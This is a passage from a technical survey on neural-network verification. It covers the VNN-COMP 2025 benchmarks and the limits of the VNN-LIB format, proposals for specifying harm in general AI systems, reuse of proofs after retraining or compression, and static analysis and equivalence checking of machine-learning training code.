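It is also hard to say which inputs a requirement should cover. A pedestrian detector doesn't have to give any particular answer for random noise. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will meet in use, but that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. The most common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. Local robustness then requires the answer to stay nearly the same within each region:

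for all x, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here x̂ is the example, ε limits the change in the input and δ limits the change in the output. The toy network outputs 1 at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the output stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so the property holds with δ = 0.2. The formula only limits how much the output changes, so a network that gives the same output for every input satisfies it, whether or not that output is correct. For classifiers, verifiers usually require the correct label as well, but that label comes from the example, not from a definition of the class.

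### What the 2025 benchmarks check

The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks across its two tracks. The table sorts them by kind of property, using the descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce.

| Kind of property | Benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, vision transformers, VGGNet16, CORA, traffic signs, YOLO, MetaRoom, distribution shift, safeNLP | 10 |
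| Engineering rules about inputs and outputs | ACAS Xu, ml4acopf (power grids), cGAN, LinearizeNN | 4 |
| Monotonicity, mixed with other properties | NN4Sys (computer systems), Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 2 |
| Control certificates | cersyve, LSNC-ReLU | 2 |
| Synthetic tests | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, ReluSplitter, two-level lattice networks | 4 |
| No description given | Collins Aerospace, CCTSDB, MalBeWare | 3 |

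Monotonicity means that increasing an input never lowers the output or, for a decreasing relation, never raises it. No benchmark tests it alone. For example, the benchmark for the Collins RUL networks, which predict how long an aircraft component will last, also tests local robustness and "if-then" rules that require the prediction to lie in a certain range.

The three benchmarks without descriptions probably concern robustness too. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists two of them as "Collins YOLO robustness" and "CCTSDB YOLO". The third, MalBeWare, involves malware classification, and *Case Study* (2024) tested malware classifiers for robustness. If all three belong in the first row, local robustness accounts for 13 of the 25 benchmarks, or 13 of the 21 that aren't synthetic.

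It also accounts for a large share of the individual queries. Three benchmarks (safeNLP, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) supplied about 1,480 of the roughly 2,700 queries in the regular track.

Most of the robustness benchmarks let pixels change independently within a small range. For the vision transformers, the limit is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. MetaRoom instead moves a camera, but by distances such as 0.00001 metres and angles such as 0.00025 degrees, much less than a robot's camera would move in normal use.

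### How the tools changed the questions

Several benchmarks began with a practical requirement, which their proposers then changed to suit the verifiers.

- **Database indexes.** A learned index predicts where a database stores a record. The original design uses a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers didn't support this switch, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. A proof about that network says nothing about the original tree.
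- **Power grids.** The ml4acopf networks predict how to run a power grid, and their predictions must respect limits on voltage, generation and the flow through each line. Checking those limits requires sines and cosines, which the VNN-LIB format lacks. The proposers therefore added layers that calculate how far each prediction breaks the limits. A mistake in these layers would be a mistake in the specification, even though they are part of the network file.
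- **Drone control.** LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of a drone. Its proposers trained a small ReLU network to imitate the drone's equations of motion, which avoids trigonometric functions. The proof applies to this imitation, and someone would have to bound its error separately to say anything about the original equations.
- **Image networks.** The α,β-CROWN team made its vision transformers shallow and narrow, and replaced one type of layer with another that is easier to handle. It also shrank the main part of the YOLO object detector.

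LinearizeNN uses a milder workaround that changes the network file but not the property being checked. The property compares the output of an aircraft's taxiing controller with a linear function of the controller's inputs. The proposers cited a limitation of VNN-LIB and added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output. On the toy network, the requirement y ≤ 2·x1 would need the same treatment. An extra connection would carry x1 past the hidden layer, the last layer would compute y − 2·x1, and the verifier would check that this new output is never positive.

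The proposers also selected and adjusted the queries. For the power-grid benchmark, they set the size of the input changes and the allowed violation by testing whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. A grid operator would set the allowed violation according to what the equipment can tolerate. The α,β-CROWN team removed the easy and the already refuted vision-transformer queries, so the share of the remaining queries that a tool proves doesn't measure how often the network is robust on ordinary images. The team also warns that the filtered set may fail to expose unsound verifiers because it contains so few known counterexamples. For CIFAR-100, the team kept queries with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to help expose such verifiers.

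### What the VNN-LIB format cannot express

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB can describe one network with one input list and one output list. This rules out many useful properties, including monotonicity, because a monotonicity query has to compare two runs of the same network. For the toy network, the query would look for two inputs that satisfy these conditions:

x1 ≤ x1′, x2 = x2′ and y > y′

No such pair exists, because raising x1 can only raise or preserve the output of each ReLU. To ask the question in VNN-LIB 1.0, a user first has to merge two copies of the network into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) that the merged file is not the one that will run in practice, and that a verifier can't reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

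The first version has other limits:

- It can't refer to hidden units.
- It has no way to say whether the numbers are exact or rounded.
- It can't refer to a data set. Each query has to spell out its own input ranges, and Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.
- It has no formally defined grammar or meaning, and Roy and colleagues report that different tools have implemented incompatible variants.

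*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), published in December 2025, announced a version that allows several networks in a query, several inputs and outputs for each network, and conditions on hidden layers. A user can declare two networks identical so that a verifier can share its bounds between them. The user must also give each network a numeric type. If the user chooses "real", the verifier may assume exact arithmetic, and the user accepts that the result may not hold for the code that runs the network. Roy and colleagues defined the meaning of every query mathematically and checked the definitions in the proof assistant Agda. They planned to use the new format in the 2026 competition.

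The new version keeps the old one's arithmetic of addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison, so the power-grid benchmark would still need its extra layers. A query can also only test whether some input satisfies a list of conditions. This covers "every input is safe", because a verifier can search for an unsafe one, but not "for every position, there is some speed at which the vehicle is safe", which combines "for every" with "there is". A query also can't limit how often a network may fail, because the language can't express probabilities.

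CAISAR, a platform built partly by PyRAT's developers, adds a richer language on top of such formats. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a user can define "robust" once, apply it to a whole data set and send the resulting queries to several verifiers. CAISAR can also handle several networks at once. Vehicle, the language from the previous section, offers similar features. Both make it easier to write down an existing requirement, but neither helps define what "contains a pedestrian" means.

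### Did ease of checking choose the properties?

Local robustness may dominate because researchers verify whatever their tools can check. The benchmarks partly support this explanation. Giving each pixel a range of values defines a box, which is the shape that bound propagation starts from. A small box leaves most units stable, so verification needs little splitting. Local robustness also requires no knowledge of the application beyond labelled examples, so anyone with a trained classifier can produce hundreds of queries automatically.

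The concern about robustness came from machine learning and would have mattered even without verifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. They found these changes by numerical optimisation, about four years before the verifiers Reluplex and Planet appeared.

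The ACAS Xu properties are stronger evidence against the explanation, since they came from engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. Reluplex left one of the ten unsettled, so the list was not limited to what the tool could do. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, network verification started with controllers and only later extended to robustness. More recent benchmarks also include demanding requirements from outside the field. The aerospace company Collins proposed the benchmark on component wear, and cersyve requires a safety condition to hold for every state in a bounded state space, which is much harder than checking a small region.

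The evidence suggests that the subjects of the properties came from real concerns, and that ease of checking then determined which version of each the benchmarks contain. Szegedy's finding was about changes that people don't notice. Slightly different lighting or a slightly different camera position wouldn't mislead a person either, yet both can change many pixels by more than 1/255. The small box became the standard test because it is easy to define and verify. Ease of checking also shaped the database and power-grid requirements, whose proposers had a practical goal but had to change the network or the tolerances.

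This argument relies on requirements that people submitted to a competition. Requirements that nobody could express in VNN-LIB never became benchmarks, so the competition probably understates how much the tools affect which properties get verified.

### Attempts to recover what people meant

#### Generated images

A second network that generates images can give a set of input images a physical meaning. In the cGAN benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four other numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier joins the two networks and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The query has five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and one of them, the distance, has a clear physical meaning. LinearizeNN similarly describes a view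 of a taxiway by the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings.

These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, so if it never produces a vehicle in fog, they don't cover fog. In cGAN, the generator and the estimator are also trained in the same process, so both could learn the same wrong appearance for 20 metres and still be consistent with each other. A separate test would have to compare the generated images with real ones.

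#### Sentences with the same meaning

The safeNLP benchmark starts from a legal requirement that chatbots disclose, when asked, that they are not human. It takes questions a user might ask to find this out, drawn from the existing R-U-A-Robot data set, and adds rewordings meant to preserve their meaning. A language model turns each version into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer throughout the smallest box containing the lists for all versions of a question. A second set of queries does the same for medical questions.

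The box includes many points that match none of the reworded sentences. Some may correspond to no sentence, and others to a sentence with a different meaning. A proof may therefore fail because of an input that can't occur. It may also succeed only if the network gives the wrong answer to a question that falls inside the box.

The malware classifiers in *Case Study*, which treat a program's bytes as an image, raise a similar difficulty. Changing those bytes may stop the program from running, whereas a photograph with slightly changed pixels still shows the same scene. The paper introduces the idea that a change to the input should be meaningful.

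#### Activation patterns

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, observe that verified regions around reference images are often too small to contain any test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) makes the same criticism of most work on verification. Geng and colleagues propose defining a class by its pattern of active hidden units. They find the units that are nearly always in the same state across examples of the class and use those states as the precondition.

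In the toy network, the pattern "both units active" covers every input with x1 ≥ |x2|, which is a quarter of the input square and far more than a small box around one point. Fixing the units also makes the query easier because it leaves fewer unstable units, and in this case none. Geng and colleagues report that their patterns covered 84% of the handwritten-digit data while still allowing verification over a large part of the input space.

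The patterns come from the trained network, so they describe what it does rather than what someone wanted it to do. If a pedestrian detector reacts to upright shapes of a certain size, a lamp post may produce the same pattern as a person. A proof would then show that the network consistently calls both pedestrians. To use the pattern as a specification, a developer would need separate evidence that the inputs matching it contain pedestrians.

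#### Concepts and mined rules

Vision-language models, trained on images with their descriptions, offer a possible source of such evidence. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Mangal and colleagues present a language for rules about concepts, such as a rule that an image classified as a truck should look more metallic than hairy. They learn a map from the hidden values of an image classifier to those of CLIP, a vision-language model, and use it to turn each rule into a condition that a solver can check. They demonstrated this on a classifier with ten classes. The rules are easy to read because they use words, but the proof depends on both the learned map and how CLIP represents "metallic". If either is wrong, the solver can prove a rule that doesn't hold for real images.

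*AutoSpec* (2024) instead derives its rules from data, for networks that control computer systems and similar applications. In four domains, it reports better results than specifications written by experts. Such rules can save experts a great deal of work, but they describe patterns in the examples, so if the examples contain a systematic mistake, the rules will require the network to repeat it. An expert's rule can be less precise, but it can also cover something the data don't show, such as what an aircraft should do in an encounter that has never happened.

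### Specifying harm for general AI systems

The problem is harder for AI systems that write text, run programs and act in many settings. Any proof that such a system is safe needs a definition of harm and a way to predict the effects of the system's actions.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes to build safety guarantees from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or the probability of a violation stays below some limit. The group includes Szegedy, the formal-methods researcher Sanjit Seshia, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex. The group accepts that the guarantee is only as good as the world model, and describes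 possible specifications ranging from narrow rules to a full account of what people want. A narrow rule may be enough to prevent a particular catastrophe, so the proposal doesn't require a complete definition of harm.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that the most serious threats are too complicated to model well enough. For example, proving that a DNA synthesizer will never produce a dangerous virus would require predicting what a new sequence does inside a human body. Biologists lack the equations and measurements to do this. On this view, better verifiers would not help much, because the missing part is knowledge about the world.

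*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, proposes using a separate AI system, trained to explain and predict rather than to act, to estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm. A safeguard would block the action if the estimate were too high. Nobody would need to write harm as a formula, because the system can interpret a description in ordinary language. But the safeguard would not provide the kind of proof this field aims for, because it depends on a trained model's interpretation of "harm". BEAVER's bounds on toxic responses have the same weakness, because they depend on a toxicity classifier.

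The two sides disagree mainly about how many serious harms a narrow rule can capture. "Never send data to a server outside this list" is a condition on a program's actions, and ordinary code can enforce it whatever the network does. Whether an answer breaks the rule "Never help anyone make a biological weapon" depends on what the user already knows and what they do with the answer. The current standard for network queries expresses properties as arithmetic over inputs, outputs and hidden values, so it cannot state the second rule. Dalrymple and colleagues would need a world model to connect those numbers to events, and nobody has built one accurate enough to support a proof about harms of this kind.

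## Does a proof survive when the network is retrained or compressed?

Proofs can be reused only in restricted settings. After a small change to the weights, a verifier can often recheck a property about twice as fast as proving it from scratch, because the old case splits or intermediate bounds still work. The speedup shrinks as the change grows, and after a large change reuse can be slower than starting again. No method yet seems to carry a proof about a large language model's behaviour over to a fine-tuned version.

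### What an edit leaves untouched in a program

If a programmer rewrites the three-line program to make it faster, a verifier has to prove again that the new version meets its contract. But the proof about the larger program that calls it 999 times relies only on that contract, so that proof still holds. Engineers call this incremental or regression verification. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) credits it with helping program verification reach industrial scale.

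Changes to a network are rarely so local. Fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on new data, can change every weight slightly. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits, rounds nearly all of them. Pruning sets some weights to zero. A proof normally depends on weights in every layer, so after such a change no step is certain to hold. The plan of the proof, which consists of the choice of units to split on and the rough size of the values in each layer, may still work.

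### Reusing the search tree

Suppose fine-tuning changes one weight in the toy network from 1 to 1.1:

h1 = 1.1·x1 + x2

To prove y ≤ 2.5 for the original network, branch and bound computed five bounds and ended with three leaves. For the new network, the verifier can skip the two bounds that failed last time and start from the leaves.

| Leaf | Old bound on y | New bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | 2 | 2 |
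| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2 | 2.1 |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2 | 2.1 |

The old tree still proves the property, with three bounds instead of five. The verifier must recompute every leaf, because the changed weight could push any of their bounds above 2.5. But reusing the tree can't cause a false proof, since its leaves cover every case whatever the weights are. If a bound is now too loose, the verifier splits that leaf further. Here the same three leaves are enough for any value of the weight from 1 to 1.5. Above 1.5 the property is false. With a weight of 1.6, for example, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give y = 2.6.

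Ugare and colleagues built this idea into a tool called IVAN. A tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so starting from the leaves avoids computing just under half the bounds. This step alone made verification less than twice as fast in nine of ten tests, and slower in one of those nine.

To save more computation, IVAN removes splits that barely improved the bounds in the original proof. If it has to split again, it favours units that helped last time. In Ugare and colleagues' worked example, a full search computes nine bounds, starting from the old leaves takes five, and starting from the pruned tree takes three. Pruning can also remove a split that the proof needs. In the toy network, splitting on h1 left the bound for one half at 3, so IVAN would drop that split and start by splitting on h2. It would then have to split on h1 after all, computing four bounds instead of three.

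The next table gives IVAN's speed-up over the same verifier starting from scratch. Numbers below 1 mean that reuse was slower. The first two columns are for quantised networks, and the others are for networks with random changes to every weight.

| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
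| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |

Hard queries sped up the most, while easy ones became slightly slower. One hard query fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because pruning the tree cut it from 345 nodes to 28. With 10% changes, the old splits no longer suited the network, and reuse slowed verification on four of the five networks. According to Ugare and colleagues, even the 2% changes alter a network more than quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning does in practice, but their main tests used quantised networks rather than fine-tuned ones. The verifier they sped up for the image networks solves linear programs on CPUs, so the gain for today's GPU-based tools could be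 quite different.

### Reusing bounds on the hidden layers

A verifier can also keep a region of hidden-layer values it has already proved safe. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) calls such a region a template. The paper's tool, FANC, starts with a small region around the hidden values for one input and enlarges it as long as it can prove the property for every point inside. If the bounds for a later query fall within the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

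Interval bounds are too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5 for the toy network, so this example uses the easier property y ≤ 4.5. It holds whenever the two ReLU outputs are each at most 2.25, and that box can serve as the template. In the changed network, the outputs are at most 2.1 and 2. Because they fit in the box and the last layer didn't change, that layer needs no new analysis. When later layers change as well, FANC has to adjust the template to make it valid for the new network. This is worthwhile if many queries share the template, such as queries about all the places where an attacker could put a small patch on one image.

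FANC proves exactly as many properties as DeepZ, the zonotope verifier it builds on. It was up to 4.1 times faster than DeepZ on networks quantised to 16 or 8 bits, with a median speedup of 1.55 times. On networks pruned by 10% to 90%, it was up to 2.8 times faster, with a median speedup of 1.48 times.

All of these networks had been trained for robustness, which probably helped. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) tested templates on many queries about the same unchanged network. Always using a template at the same layers made verification from 1.91 times faster to 14% slower. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training, the templates matched none of the queries.

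A template has to contain all the values of every query it covers, so a unit that is unstable in any of those queries is unstable in the template too. If different units are unstable in different queries, a template that covers them all has too many unstable units for its bounds to prove the property.

Das and colleagues also worked out when templates are worth using. In a network with L layers of equal cost, a template after layer k that matches a fraction ρ of the queries saves this share of the work:

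ρ·(L − k) / L

If a network has seven layers, the template is placed after the third, and 80% of queries match it, the saving is 46%, minus the time spent building and comparing templates. Templates at later layers match more often but leave less work to skip. The team's tool, FastCert, estimates the match rate from 200 sample queries per image, then chooses which layers get templates or turns templates off. It was 1.13 times faster on average than the fixed choice of layers.

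Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, keep the old enclosure of every layer's values and check the new network one layer at a time. If each new layer sends everything in the previous enclosure into the next one, and the last layer gives only safe outputs, the property still holds. Each check involves a single layer, which makes exact methods practical and lets the verifier run the checks in parallel. In the toy network, the first check fails if the old enclosure was the tight box from 0 to 2, because the first unit's output now reaches 2.1. The verifier can then skip that enclosure and check two layers together, but here that means verifying the whole network again. The method therefore needs enclosures somewhat larger than the old network's values require.

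Cheng and Yan use the same idea when the network stays the same but must handle new inputs. In their example, two inputs ranged from −1 to 1, and interval analysis bounded a unit in the second layer by 12. When the inputs could go up to 1.1, the interval bound rose to 12.4, which exceeded the bound in the old proof. An exact solver then showed that the unit never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applied. They tested their methods on a one-tenth-scale car that steers by camera, and in the best case the new proof took 0.16% of the original time.

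### Bounding the difference between two networks

Another approach is to prove that the new network's outputs stay close to the old one's. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen et al., 2020) does this by pairing each unit with its counterpart in the other network and passing bounds on their difference from layer to layer. In the toy network, h1 changes by 0.1·x1, which is at most 0.1 in size, and h2 doesn't change. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so y also changes by at most 0.1. The old proof showed that y ≤ 2, so the new network satisfies y ≤ 2.1, and the verifier doesn't have to recheck any leaves.

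Analysing the two networks separately would lose this information. Intervals put the old output between 0 and 4 and the new one between 0 and 4.1, which allows a difference of up to 4.1. In an example from *NeuroDiff* (2020), a successor to ReluDiff, separate analysis gives a range of −21.83 to 21.12 for the difference, while ReluDiff gives −3.11 to 2.56.

A bound on how much the two networks' outputs differ is also useful when nobody has written a specification, because a developer may only need to know that the compressed network behaves like the original, though the bound doesn't show that the original was correct.

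For some changes, a verifier can compute in advance how large a change the old proof will tolerate. Ugare and colleagues derive such a limit for changes to the last layer's weights. The output moves by at most the norm of the weight change (the square root of the sum of its squares) times the largest norm of the hidden values. In the original toy network, every leaf proves y ≤ 2.5 with 0.5 to spare, and the pair of ReLU outputs has a norm of at most 2. The proof therefore remains valid for any change to the output weights with a norm of up to 0.25. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, where a change can grow on its way to the output.

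### Reusing learned conflicts

The clauses a solver learns during its search are harder to transfer to a changed network. The solver uses an old tree only to choose where to split, but it treats a clause as a fact, which may no longer be true. For the original toy network, the solver learned that y > 2.5 is impossible if h1 is inactive. Suppose retraining changes the weight of x1 in h2 from 1 to 1.6. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, h1 is inactive and y is 2.6. A solver that reused the old clause would discard a branch containing a real counterexample.

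*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) therefore reuses clauses only between queries about the same network, and only when the new query is stricter than the old one. A clause learned while checking changes of up to 0.1 to an image remains true for changes of up to 0.05, but may be false for changes of up to 0.2.

They added this to Marabou and tested it on tasks that involve many related queries:

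- To find how much change a digit classifier tolerates around each of 1,000 images, average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35. The number of images solved rose from 160 to 185.
- To check certificates for a spacecraft-docking controller, Marabou repeatedly split the input region, and each part inherited the clauses from the region it came from. Average time over 491 queries fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92.
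- To find a small set of pixels that determines a traffic-sign classifier's answer, reuse made little difference to the final result. The average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

In the first task, Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but inherited conflicts closed a branch or fixed a unit only about eight times, probably because each clause lists every choice on its branch.

### Where reuse stops

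IVAN requires the old and new networks to have the same architecture, because its tree refers to particular ReLU units. Setting individual weights to zero preserves the architecture, but removing whole units, adding a layer or training a smaller network to imitate the original does not. Methods that pair the units of two networks have the same limitation.

Developers often retrain a network because it has received inputs unlike the old ones. Renewed local robustness proofs about the old images don't cover those inputs, however quickly the proofs can be reused. If developers retrained the network to correct its answer for an old image, the old property is no longer the right one to prove.

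Statistical guarantees can also carry over. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer, which gives a robustness guarantee that holds with high probability. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* reuses the original model's guarantees to certify a quantised or pruned version with far fewer samples, and reports speed-ups of up to 4.1 times.

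### Fine-tuned language models

Developers often fine-tune large language models with LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

y = (W + BA)x

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain 65,536 for a rank-8 update. Adding their product to W still usually changes every weight in the matrix.

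Recent methods for verifying fine-tuning check how the weights were changed, but they don't limit what the fine-tuned model writes. *VeriLoRA* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a claim without revealing the data behind it, to show that a LoRA update was computed correctly from the stated training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses them to show that training changed only the added matrices. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the change to the original weights stays within a set limit on its size, its rank or the number of entries changed.

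A certified limit on the weight change could in principle let the old proof stand without anyone revealing the new weights, if the limit were smaller than a margin like the one for the toy network's last layer. That would require a proof about the original model and a margin that covers all its layers. For large language models, even the proof about the original model barely exists, since current proofs cover only short responses to single prompts.

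## What can program analysis find in machine-learning code, and what does it miss?

Program analysis transferred nearly unchanged to the code people write to prepare data, train a network and serve it to users. Recent tools can prove that a plan for training a 671-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs computes the same thing as the original program. But these tools don't check the learned weights, so a network can be unreliable even when its code is correct.

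### Shapes, logarithms and leaked test data

A tensor is an array of numbers, and its shape gives its size in each dimension. Suppose a training script feeds images of 784 pixels, in batches of 64, through a layer with 100 outputs. The result has the shape 64 × 100, so the program will stop if the next layer expects 120 inputs. Some shape errors take longer to appear. With 60,000 images, the last batch contains only 32, so a line that assumes 64 rows doesn't fail until the 938th batch.

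*A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors in Deep Neural Network Training Code* (Jhoo, Park and colleagues, 2021) presents PyTea, which follows the possible paths through a PyTorch script and collects the conditions that each operation places on tensor shapes. If the conditions cannot all hold, for example because they require 100 = 120, the script has a shape error. PyTea found such errors in projects from the official PyTorch repository and in code from StackOverflow questions, within a few seconds each. Following the paths is practical because training scripts usually have few of them and simple loops. Ariadne, an IBM tool from 2018, had already tracked shapes through TensorFlow code. *Tensors Fitting Perfectly* (2021) describes a more cautious tool that reports only failures it can prove and adds optional checks while the program runs. It gives few false alarms but can miss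 errors.

Numerical faults depend on values rather than shapes. Many classifiers train on the loss −log(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. If the scores for two classes are 0 and 200, softmax gives the first class a probability of about 10^−87. The smallest positive 32-bit number is about 10^−45, so the computer stores 0, and the logarithm is minus infinity. Interval analysis can warn of this in advance because it gives p a range of 0 to 1, which includes 0. If the programmer adds 0.000001 to p, the range no longer includes 0 and the warning disappears. DEBAR, a tool from 2020, applies this kind of analysis to a network's computation graph.

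Leakage of test data is harder to notice, because the program runs normally and its results look better than they should. Suppose the training values are 1, 2 and 3, and the test value is 10. A script that subtracts the average of all four values (4) instead of the training average (2) puts information about the test value into every training example. An abstract interpreter can catch this by recording which rows of the original file may have affected each variable. After the subtraction, its record shows that every training row depends on all four original rows, including the test row.

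*LeakageDetector* (2025) lists two other common forms of data leakage, an overlap between the training and test sets and repeated use of the same test set. It describes an analysis based on abstract interpretation in NBLyzer, a tool for data-science notebooks that Pavle Subotić and colleagues developed and evaluated on 2,111 notebooks from the competition site Kaggle. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) criticises an earlier leakage analysis as only a demonstration that doesn't capture the problem's full complexity. It also explains that few such tools exist partly because Python's dynamic features make the language hard to analyse.

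### Proofs about training code

Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, which describes how a small change in that weight affects the loss. A sign error in the gradient code may not crash the program, but the model will learn badly. In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill presented Certigrad, a training system with a proof in Lean that its gradients are correct in exact arithmetic. For models that use random samples, the proof shows the gradients are correct on average.

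Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025), in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, used Lean to formalize two older kinds of network. A Hopfield network stores patterns and recovers them from incomplete input. The paper proves that such a network always settles into a stable state, and that a standard training rule stores the patterns correctly. The proof also exposed a condition on the order of updates that textbook versions of the theorem leave out. The project took about 16,000 lines of Lean. Most of the part on Boltzmann machines, which update their units randomly, relies on a definition of real numbers that a computer can't execute, so it provides theorems but no training program.

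### The original program as the specification

For large models, researchers have mostly proved a different kind of statement:

for all x, g(x) = f(x)

Here f is a simple version of the program and g is the fast version that actually runs. This requirement is attractive because f serves as the specification, so nobody has to define "contains a pedestrian" or "harmful", and a developer usually has f already. The proof doesn't show that f is right, so g will have any mistakes that f has.

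When a framework splits the training of a large model among thousands of GPUs, f and g can differ in many ways. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) searched the records of three frameworks and found 79 bugs related to this splitting. For example, suppose the original program computes 2·4 + 3·5 = 23. One GPU can compute 8 and another 15, and an operation called all-reduce then gives both GPUs the sum. If the framework leaves out the all-reduce, one GPU continues with 8 and the other with 15. The program doesn't crash, so developers may not notice the error for weeks.

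The TrainVerify tool replaces the numbers with symbols. The original program gives a1·b1 + a2·b2, but in the faulty plan the first GPU has only a1·b1. An SMT solver can find values for which the two expressions differ, such as 1 for all four symbols.

A full-size plan contains far too many symbols for the solver, so TrainVerify makes the problem smaller in two ways:

- It cuts both programs at matching points and checks each stage separately. The condition at each cut is not a box, as in CoVeNN, but an exact correspondence between the values in the two programs, and the next stage can start from that.
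- It shrinks the tensors. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, so a small product can represent a large one, as long as each sum keeps at least two terms. Lu and colleagues prove that, for operations this regular, equivalence at the small size implies equivalence at full size.

TrainVerify detected all 14 faulty plans that the team recreated from real bugs, each within a minute on a small configuration. It also exposed new faults in nnScaler, the framework it was built for. In one case, nnScaler split a text among several GPUs but not the matching table of word positions, so each GPU treated its part as the beginning of the text.

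Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, present Scalify, a tool that replaces the SMT solver with an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. Given a rule that a matrix product equals the sum of two partial products, the e-graph puts the original product and the result of the all-reduce in the same group. If the outputs of both programs are in one group, the programs are equivalent. Scalify also analyses identical layers only once, which saves a lot of time because a large language model may have more than 100 of them.

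| Model | TrainVerify, training | Scalify, inference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.2 hours | 48 seconds |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 2.4 hours | 1 min 40 s |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8.0 hours | 2 min 37 s |
| Mixtral 8x22B | – | 3 min 1 s |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 9.0 hours | – |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. TrainVerify's plans include the gradient calculations and cover up to 8,192 GPUs, while Scalify's cover only running a finished model, on 32 processor cores. TrainVerify also ran on a machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory, while Scalify's had 16 gigabytes. Even so, the gap is very large, and reusing results for identical layers probably explains part of it. Scalify detected 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's frameworks. It can fail to verify a correct program if its rules don't connect the two versions, and its soundness depends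 on those handwritten rules.

nnScaler produces both the parallel version that TrainVerify checks and the single-GPU version it uses as a reference, so a mistake in how nnScaler reads the model's code could affect both and go unnoticed. Some frameworks deliberately approximate certain operations to save time. TrainVerify lets the user substitute the exact operations during the check, but the proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one that runs.

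The usual alternative to such a proof is to compare training runs. *AutoParallel* (2026) describes a tool that chooses plans using rules meant to allow only equivalent ones. To test the resulting programs, its developers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps. Over the last 100 steps, the loss differed from that of a reference program by 0.80% on average. But dividing the reference program's work among the GPUs in another way changed the loss by 0.82%, so a bug with a smaller effect would be very hard to see in the comparison.

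### Compilers and serving systems

A tensor compiler rewrites a model's operations into faster ones, for example by merging several into one. Developers can prove its rewrite rules correct once, as TensorRight does for the compiler XLA. They can also check each compiled program against its source, a method called translation validation. *Prism* (2026) applies the same idea during a search for faster programs. It writes the original program and each candidate as expressions, then uses an e-graph to check whether they are equal under a fixed list of algebraic laws.

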